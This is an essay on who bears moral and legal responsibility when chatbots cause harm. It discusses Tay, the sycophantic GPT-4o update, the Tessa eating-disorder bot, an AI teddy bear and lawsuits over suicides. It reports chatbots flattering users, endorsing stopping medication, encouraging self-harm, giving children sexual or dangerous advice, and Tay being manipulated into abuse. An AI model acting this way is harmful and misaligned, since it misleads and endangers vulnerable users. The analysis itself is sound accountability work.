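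- **A controlled learning environment.** Developers should teach the system with volunteers, regulate what it hears, and vary the conditions to see how its behaviour changes. The environment should reinforce good contributions and isolate bad ones.
- **Law and review boards.** Governments should protect people who become part of an experiment, and something like a university's ethics board should examine every learning system that deals with the public. The authors compare Tesla's Autopilot, which was involved in a fatal collision with a truck. The Tesla driver had chosen to use an experimental technology, but the truck driver had not.
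- **Openness about what is unknown.** A review board needs all the details of the system, and especially what its developers don't understand about it.
- **Extra safeguards.** Learning systems need more testing, more filtering and a longer wait before the public meets them than ordinary software does.

The authors recommend Candid as a model for controlled learning. Candid was a social network whose software learned to recognise hostile posts but didn't write any itself, so it could mistakenly block a harmless post but couldn't insult anyone. This is a good way to limit harm, but chatbot developers can use it only during training, because a chatbot has to speak to be useful.

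The paper also says that people at Microsoft should have watched Tay closely for at least its first day, which would have kept the offensive posts from the public. It doesn't estimate how much work this would have taken. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 100 a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to approve each one, Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers at a time. A large company could have managed this for a day, but no company could review every reply to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

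The proposal fits Tay better than it fits the GPT-4o update. Wolf and colleagues define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. OpenAI, however, decided when to retrain its model and could examine each version. It had more control than Wolf and colleagues assume a developer has, so its ignorance is harder to excuse. A review board might have approved the update, because OpenAI could have presented good test results and evidence that users were satisfied. The demand for openness might have helped more, since OpenAI would have had to disclose that none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

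### Is there a gap to worry about?

Several philosophers think Matthias has misdescribed the problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology has created a gap in responsibility. He argues that pessimists, who want to halt or scale back AI because of the gap, and optimists, who try to bridge it, both wrongly assume that it exists. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People can still ask a company for reasons, demand that it change and criticise its attitude, even if nobody there intended the harm. This is a persuasive description of how people respond to failures, but it doesn't identify who in a large company should answer for them.

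Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there is no responsibility gap, because some harms are blameless and the rest are indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that people should worry instead about whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. For a chatbot, this would shift attention from a single harmful reply to how often such replies occur, how much damage they do and how hard they are to prevent.

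Peter Königs is willing to suppose responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they matter much. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he challenges pessimists to explain when gaps occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. If victims receive compensation and companies still have strong reasons to be careful, the lack of a person to blame might do little practical harm. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can consistently accept that a gap exists and be unconcerned about it, because calling something a responsibility gap means saying that something is missing that ought to be there.

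Champagne's objection is largely about words, since Königs could drop the term "gap" and keep his point. But Königs's question has a plausible answer in cases such as a suicide that follows months of conversation with a chatbot. The family may reasonably want more than money, including an explanation, an admission of fault and some assurance that the company has changed. A company can provide all of these even if no single employee deserves most of the blame.

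Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because some moral choices are tragic and people may benefit from not bearing responsibility for them. This argument could apply to a machine that allocates scarce hospital beds. It offers little defence of a chatbot that flatters its users, since OpenAI did not face a tragic choice when deciding whether to test for sycophancy.

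Many small actions can do great harm together even if each is morally neutral. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information whose work Wolf and colleagues draw on, calls this distributed morality. One thumbs-up for a flattering reply does no damage, but a very large number can teach a model to flatter everyone. Floridi therefore recommends designing the environment so that good contributions add up and bad ones are isolated, which is where the demand for a controlled learning environment comes from. The trust scores that Ju and colleagues tested are one practical way to do this.

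Floridi has also proposed that, by default, everyone who causally contributed to such a harm should bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. This has some appeal as a way to make everyone help correct a system. But it would be unfair as a theory of blame, because a user who tapped a thumbs-up would be as much to blame as the manager who approved the launch.

### When learning requires the public

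The strongest objection to blaming developers for harm nobody predicted is that they can learn some things only by releasing a system. Testers can't reproduce everything millions of people will say, and rules of politeness vary across cultures and change over time. If ignorance were never an excuse, a developer who tested a system carefully for a year would be as much to blame for unpredicted harm as one who tested it for an afternoon. Developers could avoid blame only by releasing nothing that learns, and people would lose useful systems along with harmful ones.

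This objection defeats a standard of perfect foresight but not one of reasonable care, under which a developer is to blame if it failed to take precautions a careful developer would have taken with the same knowledge. Wolf and colleagues sometimes seem to require perfect foresight, as when they call it reckless to release software without a clear sense of how it might develop. But their four demands fit reasonable care better, because a developer could meet all of them and still fail to predict a harm.

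The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions under which it is acceptable to learn about a technology's effects by putting it into use. He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of using it that they can't easily assess its benefits and risks. He treats introducing such a technology as an experiment on society and applies principles from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and distribute risks and benefits justly. His more specific conditions include that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, that the experimenters contain the risks and can stop, and that the people involved know about the experiment and can withdraw.

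Tay did badly by these conditions. Microsoft could have discovered the danger of "repeat after me" through private testing, without exposing the public to it. Tay also insulted people who had never agreed to take part, such as the game developer Zoe Quinn. Meta handled BlenderBot 3 better, since it asked adults for consent and delayed training on what they typed. The chatbot still produced offensive replies, which shows that a company can behave fairly responsibly and still fail to prevent them.

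The GPT-4o update is a mixed case. OpenAI could restore the old version quickly, and it may have needed real users to discover how people would react over weeks or months. But researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, so OpenAI didn't need to release the update to find out whether the model flattered people. By 2025 ChatGPT was a familiar product, and users had little reason to think a routine update might change how it judged their decisions.

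### Users who teach a system abuse

If developers deserve some blame for Tay, its attackers may too. Four days after the launch, Scherer (2016) noted in the Future of Life Institute essay *Tay the Racist Chatbot* that press coverage focused on the people who had talked to Tay. Most articles mentioned that Microsoft should have foreseen the problem, but many gave the impression that Twitter users had corrupted an innocent chatbot.

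Scherer has some sympathy for judging designers leniently. Restricting what a system can learn may also prevent it from learning good things, and asking users not to send racist messages would not have deterred the trolls. Meta's later experience is consistent with the second point, since many BlenderBot 3 users were hostile despite having agreed not to provoke it.

However, he gives three reasons not to put most of the blame on users. It may be impossible to find out where a system learned something, because it takes in more material than anyone could examine. Its behaviour may come from thousands of small contributions, so it would be unfair to hold any one contributor legally responsible. And people may teach it something bad by accident, or without knowing it is learning from them. He expects the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

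These reasons are strongest for ordinary users and weakest for organised attackers. Someone who typed a slur after "repeat after me" knew what Tay would post, and a screenshot could show who had typed it. That person is to blame for the post even if Tay learned nothing from it. Someone who explained the trick on a message board also encouraged others to use it.

We can blame the attackers without blaming Microsoft any less. A burglar is fully to blame for a burglary, but a caretaker who left the building unlocked has still neglected his job. The attackers meant to spread abuse. Microsoft didn't, but it could have prevented the abuse, and only Microsoft could change the system afterwards.

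Users who rewarded GPT-4o for flattering them were answering honestly when OpenAI asked whether they liked a reply. Few could have known how their answers would affect a model that 500 million people used, and some may not have known that they were training it at all.

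## How should responsibility be divided between developers and deployers?

OpenAI both developed and deployed GPT-4o, so it was clear which company was responsible for the flattery. Many other chatbots reach the public through a separate deployer, such as a charity or a toy maker that builds someone else's model into its product. When one of these chatbots harms someone, the developer and the deployer can each say, often truthfully, that the other controlled something important.

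### Five principles

Suppose the carpet retailer buys its assistant from a developer, and the assistant recommends bleach for a wool carpet. If responsibility belongs to whoever controlled the cause, the developer should answer for the advice, because its training favored cheerful replies over accurate ones. If it belongs to whoever knew the risk, the retailer seems more responsible, since it knows what bleach does to wool. The retailer could also have prevented the damage most easily, by adding one sentence about bleach to the system prompt.

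Both the developer and the deployer profit from the activity, so dividing responsibility by profit would hold both responsible, in proportions that depend on how their contract splits the income. Dividing it by ability to compensate would place it on the richer company, even if that company did everything right.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on businesses that use AI built by others, recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The list omits profit and wealth, which are more relevant to deciding who should pay than who deserves blame.

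Knowledge has to include what a reasonable check would have revealed, or a company could escape responsibility by not looking.

### Who controls what

A deployer usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that sends each user's message to the developer's computers and returns a reply. The developer therefore keeps running the model, and can keep changing it, after the deployer's product is on sale. Control in such an arrangement typically looks like this:

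| Decision | Who usually controls it | What the other party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Developer | Choose another model, or customise this one if the developer allows it |
| Model updates | Developer | Test the product again, if it knows about the update |
| System prompt | Deployer | Train the model to refuse some instructions |
| Choice of audience | Deployer | Forbid some uses and ask customers about their plans |
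| Age checks | Deployer | Require them as a condition of access |
| Monitoring | Both, for the conversations each can see | Pass on complaints and warnings |
| Withdrawal | Deployer for the product, developer for the model | Ask the other to act |

The developer usually has the stronger bargaining position. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that a large provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may need the provider for its product to work. The provider can therefore dictate the terms.

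Experts also expect the most from developers, along with the bodies that govern AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. One respondent reasoned that developers choose a model's structure and default settings. Ratings for governing bodies were similarly high. The experts were judging who should reduce the risks, not who should pay for an injury.

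### What each party can't see

The accountability horizon is Cobbe and colleagues' term for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A deployer knows its supplier, and perhaps its supplier's suppliers, but it typically has no access to the model itself and often little information about how the developer trained and tested it. The deployer can test the model by questioning it, as any user can, but an update may make the results out of date. Cobbe and colleagues note that deployers may not notice an update or may lack the capacity to assess the model again. Their first sign of trouble may be a strange reply, and they may then struggle to tell which company's component caused it.

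The developer knows the model but may not know whether a customer is using it to sell carpets or to counsel people in distress. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies that build and deploy products are better placed to understand how people will use them. A good risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, but Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody has enough of both.

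Companies could share what they know, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that they often withhold it for commercial confidentiality. Sometimes a company doesn't realise it has created a risk, or the risk appears only when two companies' work is combined. For example, a slightly agreeable model and a system prompt that asks for supportive replies might each be harmless in most products, but a chatbot with both could endorse almost anything.

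Such failures are also hard to repair. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that make faults easy to isolate and correct. A deployer can't remove the flattery from someone else's model the way a carmaker can replace a faulty brake pad, and may have no backup model ready.

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers adopt the "know your customer" checks common in financial services, although these reveal only one or two steps of the chain. A deployer can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't announce its updates, if it has another supplier. It is unclear how often deployers lack such information, because researchers have documented relatively little about which companies depend on which (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

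### Records to keep and share

After harm occurs, investigators need records that different companies hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that developers and deployers should keep. The paper is about agents, AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers, but most of the list also applies to chatbots.

It includes a full log of each conversation, with the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's reasoning and replies, the output of any filters, and timestamps. The companies should also record the exact version of the model and keep a change log of the data, feedback and learning methods behind each update. The change log is especially useful for social failures, because a conversation log can show that a chatbot flattered someone, but only the developer's records can show whether, for example, the instructions to raters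 had encouraged it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs and that companies give investigators fuller logs on request. In serious cases, investigators may also need secure access to the old version of the model to rerun the conversation.

These records often disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a chatbot gradually persuades someone to give up treatment over three months, a company that deletes conversations after 30 days will have deleted the earliest ones before anyone complains. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe. Counselling is one such setting, but people also have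 especially strong reasons to want those conversations deleted.

Companies also have a motive not to keep or share evidence against themselves, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. One remedy would be to resolve doubts against a company that failed to keep required records.

### Tessa

The public had no such records in the dispute over Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and wrote all its replies in advance. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran it as a free service. In 2022, Cass added a feature to its systems that could generate new answers.

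Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa in May 2023. At the time, NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa. Tessa told Maxwell that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots.

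The charity, NEDA, and its supplier, Cass, disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to the upgrade. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, the head of NEDA, said Cass never told the charity about the changes and that it would not have approved them. NEDA also told Cheddar that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both could be partly right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody explained this one to NEDA.

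They also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this text was scripted, while the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development denied that her team had written it. Rauws said NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

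By NEDA's account, Cass had nearly all the control over the cause and nearly all the relevant knowledge, but Cass's account is that NEDA had agreed to the upgrade and had already seen one of its failures. The contract, any notice of the upgrade and the report from early 2023 could settle much of this dispute.

Some conclusions hold on either account. The researchers had tested Tessa's scripted answers, but Cass replaced these with a feature the researchers had not tested. Cass could easily have told NEDA this explicitly. NEDA chose the audience and promoted Tessa to it, despite knowing that the chatbot had given questionable advice about food. It could have asked a few experts to try Tessa again before the promotion, since Maxwell found the problem in one conversation. Profit is a poor basis for dividing responsibility here because the service was free and NEDA is a charity.

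Neither side blamed the advice on learning from users or raters. But the case raises the same question as an update that makes a model flatter users, because the supplier changed how the chatbot worked and the organisation offering it says it didn't know.

### FoloToy's talking bear

The deployer FoloToy, a Singapore company, gave children access to a general-purpose model through Kumma, an AI teddy bear. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of the bear in November 2025. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail while running on GPT-4o. When it ran on a model from Mistral, another AI developer, it told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches.

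The testers were adults and acknowledged that children were unlikely to mention "kink" or ask the same follow-up questions. But CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) quotes them as surprised that the toy kept introducing new explicit topics by itself.

After PIRG reported the bear, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors. OpenAI told Fox Business that these rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. FoloToy stopped sales and announced a safety audit. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the bear was on sale again by 28 November.

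It is unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options in FoloToy's customer portal, but neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

FoloToy chose to make a toy for children and decided which models to offer in it. It had also seen, or could easily have seen, what the bear said with each model. The bear gave unsuitable answers with models from two developers, so FoloToy would find it hard to blame either one alone. It could have found the problem before the launch by testing the bear as PIRG did.

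OpenAI's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known. If it monitored customers as it claimed, it had some chance to notice that a toy was using GPT-4o to discuss sex. It could cut off a toy maker's access, but the toy maker could then switch to another supplier.

Developers could also ask more questions before they grant access, and those that don't ask who will use their models have a weak excuse for not knowing. In 2026 PIRG tested how easily a new customer could sign up with five developers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

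### A counselling service and a silent update

In a hypothetical case, a counselling service pays a developer $20,000 a year for a model and earns $400,000 a year from its chatbot. The developer releases an update that makes the model more agreeable and doesn't tell the service. A client then tells the chatbot he wants to stop taking his medication. The old version would have urged him to call his doctor, but the new one praises him for trusting himself. He stops, has a breakdown, and loses $1 million in treatment costs and earnings.

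The developer had most of the control over the cause because it made the update, although the service had chosen a vulnerable audience. The developer knew about the update and the service knew that its clients might stop their medication, but neither could connect the two facts.

Profit is an ambiguous basis for dividing responsibility. The service takes in 20 times as much from the chatbot as the developer does, but the developer may earn far more than either amount by selling the updated model to thousands of other customers.

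Prevention is cheapest when the developer and the service each do part of it. Suppose a set of test conversations costs the service $100 to run. To catch unannounced updates, the service would have to test every day, which would cost $36,500 a year. If the developer announced its updates and released four a year, the service could test after each one for $400 a year. So the developer should give notice and the service should test. If responsibility is assigned to the company better able to compensate people for harm, it falls on the developer, assuming the developer is the larger company.

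In this version the developer should bear most of the responsibility, because its silence prevented the service from using what it knew about its clients. Changing one fact at a time can alter this judgement:

- **The developer gives notice.** It announces a month ahead that the model will agree with users more often, and keeps the old version available. If the service switches without testing, most of the responsibility moves to the service. A notice that promises only a "warmer personality" would move much less. If the old version disappears on the same day, the service knows about the risk but can avoid it only by closing the chatbot or finding another model.
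- **The service ignores a warning.** The developer gives no notice, but a week before the harm a counsellor tells her manager that the chatbot has praised two other clients for stopping their medication. The manager leaves it running. The service now had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm, so it should bear a large share, perhaps the largest. The developer is still at fault for its silence.
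- **The developer ignores a warning.** Another customer tells the developer about similar replies, and the developer doesn't pass this on. It now knew about the specific danger as well as the update, so even more of the responsibility is its own.
- **The service hides its purpose.** It told the developer that it was building a recipe app. The developer could not have known that the update would reach people in treatment, so the service should bear most of the responsibility. If the developer never asked, its ignorance counts for less.

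None of these changes affects who profits or who can afford to pay. If responsibility depended on either one alone, the same company would pay in every version. That company would have a strong reason to prevent harm, but the other would have little reason to send a notice or act on a warning.

### When the deployer can't pay

Suppose a court finds the developer 70% responsible for the client's $1 million loss and the service 30%. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can then reclaim the other's share. Under proportionate liability, he must collect $700,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the service.

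If both companies can pay, the rules lead to the same result. The difference appears when the service is insolvent:

| Division of responsibility | Rule | Client receives | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 70%, service 30% | Full liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer 70%, service 30% | Liability by share | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer 20%, service 80% | Full liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
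| Developer 20%, service 80% | Liability by share | $200,000 | $200,000 |

In the 20% version, the service might have ignored its counsellor's warning. Full liability then makes the developer pay five times its share, which looks unfair. But liability by share leaves the client with $800,000 of the loss, although he had even less control than the developer over the service's conduct or finances.

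The rules also affect how companies choose their business partners. Suppose such a harm has a 1% chance each year, and the service could not pay its 30% share. Under full liability, this adds an expected $3,000 a year to the developer's costs for a contract worth $20,000. The developer would have reason to ask what its customers are building and to require them to carry insurance. It might also raise its prices or refuse to serve small charities, including careful ones. Under liability by share, the developer can sell to a service with no money or insurance without taking on this cost.

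Liability by share also requires somebody to calculate the shares before the client knows what he will receive. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a formal method that scores each party from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of responsibility and weights each dimension. For example, the developer might score 0.8 for control and 0.3 for knowledge, while the service scores 0.2 for control and 0.9 for knowledge. With equal weights, both average 0.55, so each would pay half. If control counts three times as much as knowledge, the averages become 0.675 and 0.375, and the developer's share rises to 64%.

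The paper recommends recording the weights explicitly, which would make the calculation easier to challenge. But evidence about the accident can't determine whether control should count three times as much as knowledge. Under full liability, the companies can argue about the weights afterwards, so the client doesn't have to wait. This is an advantage to the client when the companies hold nearly all the records.

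For serious injuries, full liability therefore seems the better rule, provided that the developer's fault contributed to the harm. Compulsory insurance for deployers in fields such as counselling would make this rule less harsh. A compromise would divide an insolvent company's share between the client and the remaining company, which would spread the unfairness but not remove it. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the difficulty of tracing blame among many parties has already led some people to go further and argue for strict liability, which doesn't require fault, and for making whole enterprises liable.

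### Shifting responsibility by contract

Developers can also try to settle the division in advance by contract. Cobbe and colleagues describe service agreements in which providers disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services but reserve the right to change or withdraw those services at will. Smaller customers usually have to accept a standard contract. Software companies in the 1990s similarly used licences to protect their ownership of a program and deny responsibility for its defects. But an AI provider can keep control of its product after the customer starts using it, so it has less excuse for disclaiming the consequences.

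Usage policies transfer duties in a less obvious way. By forbidding any use that endangers minors, OpenAI made FoloToy responsible for keeping the bear's conversations suitable for children. This is reasonable for decisions that a toy maker controls, such as which toys to connect to the model and what instructions to give it. It is less reasonable to make a deployer promise that a model will never produce a harmful reply, because the deployer can't inspect the model or stop the developer from changing it.

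*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems and their components, similarly concludes that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. A contract clause that permits upgrades, like the one Rauws described in NEDA's agreement, also doesn't prove that the customer understood a particular upgrade or had a chance to refuse it.

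Contracts could instead give each company what it needs to do its part. The counselling service could ask for a month's notice of updates, a plain description of changes in behaviour, and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. The developer could ask for an honest account of the intended audience, prompt reports of harmful replies, and proof of insurance. They could also agree on how long to keep logs and who may see them.

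A small charity rarely has the bargaining power to get such terms, so governments or industry bodies have reason to set minimum ones. The client never signed the agreement between the developer and the deployer, so it should not reduce what they owe him. A developer can protect itself with an indemnity, in which the deployer promises to repay whatever the developer has to pay out, but this is worth little if the deployer is insolvent.

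## What does the law hold developers and deployers liable for?

Courts and legislatures decide what developers and deployers owe an injured user, regardless of any contract between the two companies. By early December 2026, they had answered only part of the question. American judges had let some claims about chatbots go forward, and companies had settled a few. No court appears to have reached a verdict on whether a developer must pay for a death or breakdown that followed conversations with its chatbot. European Union legislation explicitly mentions learning systems, but the EU's courts have yet to apply it.

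### The main legal terms

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the company built it exactly as planned. Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that the seller knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise for themselves. To prove causation, the claimant must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct or the defect. A harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable company could have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if it could not have predicted the particular victim.

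Social failures fit the idea of a design defect fairly well. In product law, a manufacturing defect is one item's departure from its design, such as a loose wheel on a new car. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as a shape that makes a car prone to roll over. A chatbot that flatters people because its developer rewarded approval is more like the second case.

Strict liability for defects, which doesn't require fault, generally applies to products but not to services, so much of the American litigation is about whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

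### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed American ruling so far is an *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on the company's app, Character.AI, which imitates fictional people, and had apparently fallen in love with one of them. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier developed language models.

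The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's order of 21 May 2025 therefore does not establish what caused Sewell's death.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia objected to both the content (sexual conversations and remarks about suicide) and the design (the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material). Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

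Sycophancy is hard to classify as either expression or design. A sentence that praises a user for stopping his medication is an expression, but a tendency to praise whatever users propose comes from how the developer trained the model. Conway's order discusses human mannerisms and missing safeguards, not training on approval, so it doesn't settle whether a learned tendency counts as design.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all the claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she declined to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She drew on an earlier opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language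 model. A developer that relies on this defence may have to explain how the output expresses a human choice, and would then find it harder to argue that nobody chose the output.

On negligence, Conway rejected the argument that the company had a special duty because it controlled the app. Florida law usually reserves that duty for those with custody of a person, such as a hospital. She did find a duty, because anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the risks, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Under this standard, a developer isn't excused merely because it can't predict exactly what a learning system will do.

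Conway also allowed the failure-to-warn claim to proceed. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway did not require her to show that she usually heeded warnings. Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

### Google as a maker of components

The part of the order about Google matters most for developers whose models other companies build into products. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective.

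Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied specialised computing that the app could not exist without. If true, this could make Google liable as a component maker. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted wrongdoing to proceed. That claim requires actual knowledge, and internal reports on the dangers of Google's earlier model could be evidence of it.

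Google rejected this account. Its spokesperson, quoted in Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, said the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

These claims never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreement was in principle and still needed final terms and court approval. According to ABC17 News, the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. A settlement doesn't establish who was at fault.

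Lawyers disagree about how much the order decided. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new doctrines. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's side, says it is still unsettled whether the chatbot is a product. Conway answered that question for the design claims before her, but she is a trial judge who ruled at an early stage, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling.

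*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more critical. It says that generative AI tends to tell people what they want to hear, so this kind of "encouragement" is currently inherent in such models. If that were right, plaintiffs would struggle to show that a safer design was available, which many American courts require in a design-defect case. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models differed widely on the same sycophancy test, and a plaintiff could cite this to argue that a developer had alternatives.

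### The families' cases against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

OpenAI denied liability in its formal answer that November. It said Adam had shown serious risk factors, including thoughts of suicide, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards or using the service for self-harm.

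The argument from prior risk concerns causation. A company can be liable for harming someone who was already vulnerable, but the family has to show that ChatGPT made a difference. The argument from the terms of use is weaker if OpenAI means that banning a use makes it unforeseeable. In 2020, an OpenAI employee had seen a model give dangerous guidance on suicide, and the company could have expected some teenagers to ignore the terms. A jury might still consider deliberate efforts to get around safeguards when deciding how much of the harm OpenAI caused.

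The Raine case also shows why records of model versions matter. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that it later withdrew. That update can't have caused his death, so his parents need evidence about the earlier version he used. OpenAI's admissions about the update are at most indirect evidence of how it trained and tested its models.

A court order in February 2026 brought this and other cases together before one judge for their early stages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the request that led to the order. Five were about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four included a claim that ChatGPT had broken a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim is hard to apply to a model, because the plaintiffs have to show that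 somebody at the company acted deliberately.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", and that OpenAI describes it as a "software based service". It expects a dispute about Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It doubts that this defence will succeed, because users do not write a chatbot's replies and the plaintiffs are challenging the chatbot's design.

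The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the number of coordinated cases had grown to 33 by December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Coordination saves the courts work but does not indicate whether the claims are true.

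A federal ruling from 13 April 2026 also did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he killed before killing himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Her estate had already sued in a California court, so OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out his estate's federal case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg refused because the question of what caused her death is not necessarily the same as the question of what caused his.

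A newer case resembles the earlier example of a counselling client who stops his medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan allege GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for her to stop her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. No court has tested these allegations.

### When a user harms somebody else

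Other plaintiffs say OpenAI should have protected people who never used ChatGPT. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that 41 lawsuits followed, from survivors, relatives, the school district and the provincial government. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded the case didn't meet its threshold for contacting them.

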